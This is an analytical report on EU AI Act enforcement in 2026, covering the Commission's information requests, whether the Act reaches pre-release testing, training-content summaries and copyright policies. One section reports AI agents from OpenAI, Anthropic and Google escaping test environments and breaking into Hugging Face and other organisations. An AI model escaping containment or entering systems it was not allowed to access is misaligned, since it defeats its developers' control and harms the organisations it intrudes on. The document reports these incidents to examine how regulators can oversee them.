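Several providers publish reports of the misuse they have found. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so Anthropic had to notice what the accounts had in common. The report is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can analyse traffic across accounts. It does not show how long the campaigns ran before Anthropic noticed them, or how many others it missed.

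Counts of closed accounts are harder to interpret. If a provider closes 10,000 accounts in one half-year and 20,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the provider's rules may have become stricter. One person can also open 50 accounts, so the count doesn't show how many people were involved.

Banning an account may not end the danger either, even if enforcement figures count the ban as a success. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that in June 2025 it had banned an account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had considered telling the police at the time but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. It later found that the same person had opened a second account.

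Published reports mostly describe cases that the provider caught and chose to discuss. They rarely give the number of false alarms, the share of traffic that nobody scanned, or the number of victims in the EU. The AI Office can demand those figures in an information request.

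## Whether the questions reach models that were still being tested

The incidents that alarmed the public in the summer of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models, so monitoring after release would not have caught them. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests, and therefore about whether the AI Office can demand answers about them.

### What the companies disclosed

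In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. On Friday 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). Borak also lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents before the requests went out, but later reports of questions about particular incidents name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

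According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google similarly disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a security test. The announcement came too late to have prompted the August letters.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before their public disclosures, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in. The notification is some evidence against the view that the Act does not cover testing, although a cautious company may report an incident without conceding that it had to.

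OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in which its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Act required a report and that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not send one. If so, the Commission must believe either that the duty to report serious incidents can apply during testing or that the models were already on the market.

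### Which requests concerned the incidents

In August, the connection between the letters and the incidents came from journalists. Euractiv and Borak both pointed out that the requests followed the incidents, but Virkkunen's quoted answers to Euractiv do not mention the incidents.

By October Virkkunen was discussing the two together. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and had asked, under the heading of security, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She had not mentioned this question to Euractiv. It may have been in the August letters, or she may have described the letters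 to suit the meeting's subject.

Several reports then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but they describe the requests differently.

| Report | What the two companies had to answer | When the Commission asked |
|---|---|---|
| Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), 12 October | Questions about security risks, presented alongside the requests to more than 30 companies | No separate date |
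| Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews of 14 October | Questions about the two summer incidents, after voluntary documents had proved insufficient | No date |
| Uuk, relaying Rapporteur, 24 November | "Additional" questions about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and changes in safety practice | No date |
| Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg, 6 December | More detail on the break-ins and on any victims based in the EU | October |

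Some of this evidence points back to August. Virkkunen's remarks in Dublin on 14 October repeated themes from her August interview, and Constantin notes that she named no companies there. According to Inside IT, she told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. None of these reports connects a Chinese company with the break-ins, so she was probably talking about the wider round of requests. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), which covers her remarks of 9 October, also dates the requests to late August.

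Other details suggest a separate request. The Commission may have left both companies off the August list because it was in close dialogue with them, which would fit Euronews's account that voluntary documents came before a formal demand. Bloomberg's October date would also fit, but it is not conclusive because Virkkunen first named the two companies that month, and other outlets had already mistaken an announcement date for the date the letters were sent.

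The Commission therefore probably questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in more than one round. The general questions may have reached them in August, and the questions about particular incidents came afterwards, by late November. The Commission had replies from both companies by 4 December. The order matters for the legal dispute because a question about one particular test in July might depend on whether the Act covers that test, but a general question about how a company contains its models does not.

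### The argument that the Act does not cover testing

Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks the law was not written with agents escaping from tests in mind, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

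Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55 attach to general-purpose AI models that it has placed on the EU market.
2. The Act leaves out earlier work. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model those used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before release.
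3. The models in the summer's incidents were in testing.
4. So the duties did not apply to what happened, and the Commission has no compliance to assess and nothing to ask about.

The Commission's position is broader. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Virkkunen likewise said in October that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International.

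### Duties before release

The first premise is mostly right. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. Recital 97 says that model providers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market, which is about as close as the Act comes to stating Scannell's view directly.

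At least one duty, though, seems to begin while a model is still in development. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. Recital 112 explains that a provider can know this before training ends, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. The recital also says the notice helps the AI Office anticipate a release.

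Recital 114 also calls for evaluations of a model "prior to its first placing on the market", but this doesn't prove that the AI Office can supervise the testing as it happens. A company that releases a model in October may only have to show in October that it evaluated the model properly in September. On that reading, the Office could review the tests of every model that reached the market, but not those of a model the company abandoned before release.

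Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers. This is consistent with Recital 97, which exempts a company's own use of its model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If a laboratory used an unreleased model to run part of a chatbot service sold in Europe, the model would be on the market even though customers could not select it.

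The Commission might try to apply the same rule to the break-ins, but it would be safer relying on something else. Bot Mutiny relays Euronews's report that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and if the incident exposed their personal data, it affected their rights. But the recital is about what a company uses its model for, and OpenAI was not using its agents to enter Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

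### Where testing ends

The second premise raises the question of whether an activity is still testing once an agent has entered another company's computers.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Trying out recruitment software on real applicants fits this definition, but an agent's escape from a simulated network does not, because the company planned no test outside. The Act therefore covers a carefully supervised trial but perhaps not an uncontrolled escape. This is an odd result, and a court might look for a way around it.

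"We won't enforce in the testing phase," a Commission official told Euronews anonymously, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Article 2(8) contains no such trigger. A significant impact on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition doesn't determine which models the Act covers. The comparison with a virus also supports the Commission's position less than it seems to. Laboratory safety rules apply before anything escapes because their purpose is to prevent escapes. If the AI Act applied only from the moment of escape, OpenAI would have had no duty under it to build a secure test environment, and the Commission would have no earlier failure to investigate.

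The official's remark makes more sense as a statement of priorities. The duties would then apply throughout a model's life, as the Commission told Soares, but the Office would not intervene in tests unless they caused harm outside the test itself. This reading still requires a legal basis for duties before release.

Scannell's argument about "putting into service" is stronger. The Act uses that term for AI systems and ties it to first use for the system's intended purpose, so an escape does not qualify. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models sufficient to cover AI agents, but that does not help it here, because the model inside an agent is still subject to the exclusion for prototypes.

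### Models already on sale

The third premise is the weakest, because a company can test a model that it already sells. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before the model reaches the market. One of the models METR investigated was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. If OpenAI was already supplying it in the EU when the agents broke out, the exclusion did not cover tests of it, and OpenAI had all the duties of Article 55 for it. A release limited to the United States would not have ended the exclusion.

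The main model in the incident was a different one, which OpenAI has since deactivated. Whether it was also on the market depends partly on what counts as one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

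Suppose a laboratory finishes a pre-training run in January, sells a chatbot model based on it from April, and trains that model further for hacking tests in July. In the Commission's view, the July version is a later stage of the April model, so it is already on the market and the exclusion has expired. Removing a model's refusals for a security test would not create a new model either. If the July version were instead based on a fresh pre-training run started in May, it would be a new model and the exclusion could still apply.

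This rule gives the Commission a basis for asking about many tests, because laboratories often build several versions of a model from one training run. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a provider could object that a version no customer has used is not on the market in any ordinary sense. The provider would also have to explain why renaming an updated model should let it avoid the Act.

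### What "development" means in Article 55(1)(b)

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that arise from the "development" of their models, as well as those that arise from selling or using them. The Commission's best textual argument is that the word "development" must have some effect, and an agent escaping during development is an obvious example of a risk that stems from it. Recital 110 supports this reading, since under it systemic risks can arise along the entire life cycle of a model.

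The word "development" in Article 55 can be read more narrowly. If a company trains a model on material about dangerous viruses, for example, the resulting risk stems from development even if the harm comes only when customers use the model. The word also covers further development after release. It would therefore serve a purpose in Article 55 even if the Act does not cover prototypes.

The Commission faces a second difficulty. Article 55(1)(b) covers the risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but Article 3(63) excludes models used only for prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. On a strict reading, Article 55 therefore does not apply to prototypes. The Commission would have to persuade a court that the reference to development, together with the recitals, outweighs the definition and Article 2(8). It might succeed, since a law against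 large-scale risks would be strange if it did not cover models when they are most powerful and least tested. But for a wholly new model that never reached customers, the text better supports Scannell's position.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious than Scannell. He told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released, because the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Brando Benifei, who was a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Commission has the powers it needs, but the ones he lists are for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". His view is good evidence of what the lawmakers wanted, but it does not settle whether the powers cover prototypes.

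Even if the AI Act does not otherwise apply, Article 2(8) requires laboratories to follow other EU law when testing models, including data protection rules. Gori also points to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether an AI company should be able to rely on that claim alone, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

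### What the Commission could ask

Article 91 covers any information needed to assess a provider's compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both provide models on the EU market. If the people and test environments that failed to contain a prototype in July also handle models now on sale, the failure is evidence of how well the company manages the risks of those models. The Commission can therefore ask about it without first proving that the Act applied to the prototype.

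Stanciuc relays a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They may mean that the research itself breached the Act, which would raise all the difficulties above again. But the Commission could also examine whether the provider's assessment of its released models properly accounted for what the research revealed. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, and Soares notes that signatories promise to reassess risks after serious incidents. The Code can't extend the Act to models the Act leaves out, but it makes an unexplained failure to reassess a released model harder to defend.

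The Commission can also ask for the facts that decide whether the Act applies. Otherwise, a company could end an inquiry by saying that a model was experimental, and the Commission could not check whether customers in the EU were already using it.

The table applies these points to a company that already has a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The answers are inferences from the Act, and no court has ruled on them.

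| Question | If the tested model was already on the EU market | If the tested model was new and unreleased |
|---|---|---|
| How does the company contain models during tests? | Yes | Yes, where the same practices affect models on sale |
| When and where did it first supply the model, and from which pre-training run does it come? | Yes | Yes, to settle whether the Act applies |
| Has the model crossed the threshold for systemic risk? | Yes | Probably, because of the early notice under Article 52 |
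| What happened in the break-out, and whom in the EU did it affect? | Yes | Probably, as far as the answer bears on models on sale |
| What changed afterwards in the company's risk assessments? | Yes | Yes, for its models on sale |
| Where are the full technical documentation and the training-content summary? | Yes | No, not before release |

By this measure, companies would find it hard to resist most of the questions reported in November. The questions about the number of incidents and changes in safety practice concern how each company runs its whole business. The question about monitoring new frontier models is harder to resist for models already on sale than for unreleased ones. A company could much more easily resist a demand for every test result from a prototype it had abandoned, unless the Commission could explain what those results would show about a model on the market.

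Even if the Commission can ask about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, it may not be able to fine the companies for them. The incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine model providers began. A company could object to a fine for conduct that had ended by then, even though the duties themselves were already a year old. Practices that continued into August would be a safer basis for a case, and the question about what the companies have since changed would help the Commission identify them.

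Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares's article that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and is using another. It can answer a question about an unreleased model in much the same way. But if the company later releases that model in the EU, the exclusion no longer applies, and the Office can ask how the company tested the model and whether it ever got out.

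Article 91 is addressed to providers, so the Commission would have great difficulty using it to send even a simple request for information to a company with no model on the EU market. This would apply to a laboratory that built the most capable model in the world and used it only for its own research, even if its agents hacked a hospital in Lyon.

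## The public summary of training content

The copyright half of the August requests partly concerned the training-content summary, which anyone should be able to read. Virkkunen gave Euractiv two reasons for contacting a developer: a missing summary and unanswered enquiries about copyright. Either was apparently enough, so a company with a complete summary could still have received a letter for not answering copyright enquiries.

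This summary is probably what officials meant by "transparency". Labelling AI output under Article 50 is a separate duty, and a company can label every image its product makes without disclosing which photographers' work it trained on. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) covers both duties in one short article.

### What the template asks for

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office. The European Commission issued the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must use it, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. They must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, by the day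 the model is released in the EU.

The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and includes public-domain material. It does not have to cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

| Part of the template | What the provider states | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model, release date, any base model, languages, date of the latest data, and size within one of three ranges | Exact size and the mix of sources |
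| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| 2.2 Private datasets from others | Whether it has licences from rightsholders and for what kind of content; names of other private datasets if publicly known | Names of licensors, and of datasets that are not publicly known |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, types of site, and a list of the main domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
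| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | The data themselves |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | Amounts |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned | Titles |
| 3. Data processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content | How it selects data to improve the model |

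The section on synthetic data covers distillation, so a laboratory that trained its model on a competitor's answers has to name the competitor's model.

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. A provider that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text (a token is a word or part of a word) must therefore name every dataset above 300 billion tokens. A collection of 150 billion tokens, which could hold about a million novels, needs only a general description. The notice forbids splitting a dataset to get below the threshold.

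An earlier draft, outlined in the European AI Office's slides *Template for summary of training data* (2025) and shown to stakeholders that January, set the threshold for large datasets at 5%, which would have let providers leave more of them unnamed. The draft was stricter in other respects. It would have required providers to give actual figures for the amount of data from each kind of source, and to name large private datasets even if they were not publicly known.

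Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the change from precise figures to broad ranges. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed its own version of the template. Its criticism has become more persuasive as models have grown, because the top range for text begins at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. OpenAI ticked the top range for text, images, audio and video in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, and would have ticked the same boxes if it had trained the model on five times as much data.

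### The list of scraped domains

For a publisher, the most useful part of the template is the list of websites. A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped and used for training, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. (A footnote in the notice leaves out "whichever is lower", but the template itself includes it, and so does the European Commission's *General FAQ*.)

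| Provider | Domains used | Calculation | Domains to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 3,000,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| Small company | 3,000,000 | 5% would be 150,000, so the limit of 1,000 applies | 1,000 |
| Small company | 12,000 | 5% is below the limit of 1,000 | 600 |

The 1,000-domain limit affects a small company only if it has used more than 20,000 domains. The January draft excluded models with systemic risk from this relief, but the final template does not. A start-up with 200 employees could therefore train one of the world's most capable models on three million websites and name only one in every 3,000 of them.

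Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported within weeks of publication that the rule was unclear. It does not specify whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to all content together, or how to measure size. These choices can determine which sites appear on the list. A newspaper with a million 5-kilobyte articles holds 5 gigabytes of text, while a site with 100 one-gigabyte videos holds 100 gigabytes, so ranking all sites by file size would put the video site far ahead. Under the template, the list should be "representative" across types of content, which suggests that a provider should not let video crowd out text, but the template gives no formula.

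Even a complete list of domains covers only what the provider scraped or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of much of the web, counts as a public dataset, so the list does not have to include a newspaper whose articles reached the model only through that archive. The newspaper's owner has to find out which edition of Common Crawl the provider used and then search it.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers did not name the edition and that none had listed the websites it crawled. That was on 7 August, less than three weeks before the requests went out.

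OpenAI still had not done so a week later. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, fills the field for domain names with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form". That defence looks weak, because the template calls for names like "example.com" and suggests supplying them as a downloadable file, and because no reader can check whether a particular website is a "region-specific portal".

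### What "sufficiently detailed" means

Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It suggests listing the main data collections and explaining the other sources in prose. The Commission concludes that a provider must account for every type of source but doesn't have to list individual works, because a list of works would no longer be a summary.

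Rightsholders had asked for such a list. In France, a task force of the CSPLA (2024), a council that advises the culture ministry on copyright, argued that the Act's text does not rule out listing the protected content used in training. That reading is plausible, since "sufficiently detailed" could mean detailed enough for a novelist to find her novel. The Commission chose not to require such a list, and Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to follow the Office's template. A provider that fills it in properly therefore faces little legal risk from the argument, unless a court rules that the template is too lenient.

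Rightsholders complain, correctly, that the summary does not list individual works and so does not show whether a provider used theirs. The AI Office will not establish this either, because it checks whether the provider has completed the form, not whether a particular work was in the data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders still have to prove in court that a provider used their content.

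A case at the EU's Court of Justice shows how a lack of evidence about training content can hurt a publisher's case. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and the national court asked, among other things, whether training on the publisher's articles was lawful. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on 3 November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. The opinion does not bind the Court. The national court referred the case in the spring of 2025, before any provider had to publish a summary, so the dispute doesn't show that the summaries have failed.

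The Commission answers that the summary is a starting point. The summary lists only domains whose content the provider used for training, so a publisher that finds its domain there knows that some of its content was used. For domains that are not listed, the notice recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped them. It also cites EU rules that allow courts to order the disclosure of information in infringement cases. The list would be valuable if providers supplied it, but answering requests is voluntary and a court order requires a lawsuit. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, observes that providers have to list only the most relevant domains, which leaves small online publishers dependent on requests and lawsuits, the two weaker options.

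Providers object that detailed disclosure gives away trade secrets. In the Office's consultation, they opposed naming individual works or web addresses, or giving the exact proportions of their data. The objection has some merit, because finding out which sites improve a model takes expensive experiments, and a competitor could save money by copying the result.

The template addresses most of the trade-secret objection. The Office's slides describe its approach as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". A provider does not have to disclose its data proportions, its filters or the names of its licensors. Even the domain list need not reveal much, because the template does not require the provider to rank the domains by size or state how much it took from each. The Commission says it weighed trade secrets against rightsholders' interests when it decided what each field should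 contain. A provider that leaves a mandatory field vague to protect its secrets is changing that balance in its own favour.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the vagueness better than fear of competitors. The Law Society also warns that the disclosures could expose providers to legal action. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. An entry for reddit.com might have helped Reddit's case. But under recital 107, one purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights, so legal risk can hardly justify leaving the entry out.

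Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what is in a dataset does not reveal the practices, standards and rationales that shaped it. The template supports this criticism, since its section on illegal content expressly excludes the choices a provider makes to improve its model. This omission may not matter to a publisher looking for its own articles, but a researcher who wants to know why a model writes poor Maltese would learn from the summary only which languages were in the data.

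### Older models, new versions and fine-tuned models

The extension for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also applies to the summary, which is due by 2 August 2027. If the provider of one of these older models cannot reconstruct some of the information without disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gap. For example, a laboratory that scraped forums in 2021 without recording which ones could use this rule for an older model, but not for one released in September 2025.

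OpenAI released its open-weight model GPT-OSS on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off for the transition period, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 the same day. AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades summaries as they appear, lists both models' summaries as missing. The listing looks right for GPT-OSS, which appears to have been a new model. Claude Opus 4.1, however, followed Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. If both versions came from one pre-training run, Anthropic could argue that they are one model under the Commission's guidelines and that its summary is not due until 2027.

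The notice does not settle whether a later version of an older model keeps the extra time. Suppose a provider released a model in May 2025, trained it further on newspaper articles and released the result in March 2026. The notice requires a summary to be updated every six months if further training requires it, or sooner if the change is significant. It also lets the summary for a new version cover only the added data, with a link to the summary of the original. The original in this example has no summary yet, so the provider might say there is nothing to update. Publishing a short summary of the newspaper articles would be safer and take little work.

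Newer models raise the same versioning problem. OpenAI states that its disclosures on the types and amounts of data in GPT-6 Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The notice allows one summary for several versions only if the summaries would otherwise be identical, and OpenAI could not know in September what data it would add in the spring. The statement may be true of the next version, but OpenAI still has a duty to update its summary.

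OpenAI had also published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models METR investigated after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Lab notes that this could be lawful if Luna were the base model for Sol, but it intends to treat such models as separate. OpenAI could have made clear whether Luna's summary also covers Sol by naming in it the versions it covers.

Open-source models need a summary too, even if the provider gives the model away and publishes its entire training set, though publishing the data makes the summary easy to write. A hobbyist's model may be too small to count as a general-purpose model, in which case it doesn't need a summary. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as an indicative minimum for models that generate language, images or video.

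A company that fine-tunes another company's model usually doesn't have to publish a summary. According to Steptoe, it becomes a provider if it changes the model significantly, and the indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training computation. If the original training took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. A law firm that uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune the model on its own contracts is far below the threshold. A company that uses 3 × 10^24 operations to add Asian languages becomes the provider of a new model and has to publish a summary.

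That summary covers only the new data and names the original model. If the original provider has not published its own summary, perhaps because it has until 2027 to do so, readers can learn only about the Asian-language data.

### What providers have published

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, almost no providers had complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched model pages, legal pages and technical reports and found four summaries, published by Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. Microsoft had posted a similar document for its model Phi-4 without calling it a summary under the Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working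 out what the rules required.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that three major providers released new models without proper summaries although all three had signed the Code of Practice. Signing did not add to the Act's requirements for summaries, but it makes it harder for the providers to claim credibly that they were confused about the rules.

In the study, one researcher graded the five documents against 242 criteria, marking each as met, partly met or not met, and a second researcher checked the marks. The criteria for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency grade. Those for accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness grade, meaning how far a reader could act on the information. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 came last, with 33% and 25%. In the Phi-4 document,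 the answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model was that the company follows the law on personal information.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article by the same researchers, argues that if small teams can fill in the form, rich laboratories can too. The comparison is fair on effort but less fair on legal risk, because Bria trains only on licensed material and so has little to disclose and little to fear from rightsholders.

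The numbers then rose quickly.

| Count by the researchers | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4, plus Microsoft's document | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest count on the Lab's website | 80 | 46 |

The requests may have contributed to the increase after August, but the increase is not good evidence that they worked, because companies also released new models in the meantime and the researchers kept searching. In the latest count, 16 summaries had not yet been graded. Of these, 12 were Microsoft's, including one for Phi-1, a 2023 model whose summary is not due until 2027.

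Of the 46 models without a summary, 14 are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. All three companies have published summaries for other models. The list is also incomplete, and the Lab calls its analysis preliminary. In August the Lab found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. By the latest count Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published theirs, but Moonshot and Alibaba were not listed as either having or lacking summaries.

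Most of the summaries are mediocre. The Lab has graded 64 of them, and 27 scored below a C for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only seven got an A or A+, all from small or open-source developers such as the French company Pleias.

These grades do not measure legal compliance. To reward providers that volunteer more information, the researchers count the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider could do everything the Act requires and still miss an A. Averaging can also make a grade too generous. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency although it names no domains, and a publisher might reasonably consider the domain field more important than all the others together.

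The Lab also found faults in August that are easier to judge. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Google used one document for whole families of models. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters against illegal content, which does not make clear whether it did. Several summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

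Even a fully completed form can be unclear. OpenAI says that it crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded only in 2015. Somebody else may have collected the earliest material, or the dates may refer to the pages rather than the crawling. On licences from rightsholders, OpenAI added an "other" box to the template's "yes" and "no", and ticked it. It also answered that it had not trained the model on users' interactions with the model, which is true of almost any model before its release, but said in the next answer that it may have used people's conversations with ChatGPT.

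The 20 models without a summary in the Lab's August figure are too few to account for requests to more than 30 companies. Some recipients must therefore have been asked because their summaries were poor or because they had not answered about copyright, unless the Office knew of many missing summaries that the researchers had overlooked. That is quite possible, given the Chinese developers.

A company that received a request could send the Office the full list of domains in confidence. The Office could then check the list against the template, but the company would still have to publish the same list.

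## The policy for complying with EU copyright law

The August requests also required more than 30 companies to detail how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. Read literally, that question goes beyond the AI Office's powers, because Article 91 covers information about compliance with the AI Act, and copyright law is separate. The corresponding duty in the Act is in Article 53(1)(c), which requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. No official has described the individual questions, but that provision and the Code of Practice show what a provider should be able to answer.

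The policy must in particular require the provider to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the EU's copyright directive (Directive 2019/790), using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

### The exception for text and data mining

To train a model, a laboratory downloads, cleans and stores huge numbers of texts and images, and each step involves copying. EU law normally requires the rightsholder's permission to copy a protected work. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining. In the passage Szpunar quotes, the directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

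Commercial companies can use the exception if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means something like a machine-readable signal. A developer that wants to use reserved work needs permission. If a photographer posts her pictures without a reservation, a company can train on them without asking or paying her. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the separate exception in Article 3 of the directive, which covers scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies.

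Lawyers disagree about which signals count as machine-readable. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* describes the prevailing view that a sentence in ordinary language doesn't count, and that a website needs something like a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers. A Hamburg court took the opposite view in 2024, in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets. In December 2025 an appeal court held that the plain-language reservation in that case had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

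The answer may therefore change as software improves. In 2026, a developer of language models would find it hard to argue that its software cannot interpret the sentence "You may not use our articles to train AI".

### The five measures in the Code

The Code's copyright chapter turns the duty into five measures. The last column of the table is inference.

| Measure | What signatories promise | What a provider could send |
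|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Written policy | One up-to-date document for all their models on the EU market, with responsibilities assigned | The document, its earlier versions, and the people responsible for it |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers, or crawl sites that European authorities recognise as persistent commercial pirates | Crawler settings, the list of blocked sites and the date of its last update |
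| 1.3 Opt-outs | To follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable signals, and publish information about their crawlers | Crawler names, saved robots.txt files, logs of pages skipped |
| 1.4 Outputs | Technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content, and a ban on infringing uses | Test results, a description of the filters, the terms of use |
| 1.5 Complaints | A contact point and an electronic complaints procedure | The number of complaints, response times and outcomes |

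The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy, so the AI Office may have to request the full document to see it. The version history matters too, because a policy dated 25 August 2026 would satisfy a request for the document but suggest that the company had gone without one for a year.

The measure on lawful access covers only web crawling. A company that obtained books from pirate libraries through a file-sharing network could say that it used no crawler, but the directive's condition of lawful access would still apply. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over books downloaded from such libraries. A provider should therefore explain how it checks all the data it buys, downloads, scans or crawls.

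The Code specifically names only one opt-out signal, robots.txt. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, its reply to a resolution that Parliament adopted in March 2026, says that signatories will also respect signals adopted by standards organisations or identified through an EU-level process. That process was still under way when the Commission replied. If it was unfinished in August, a signatory could hardly have broken the Code by failing to respect a signal that had not yet been agreed, though a court might still consider that signal a valid opt-out under the directive.

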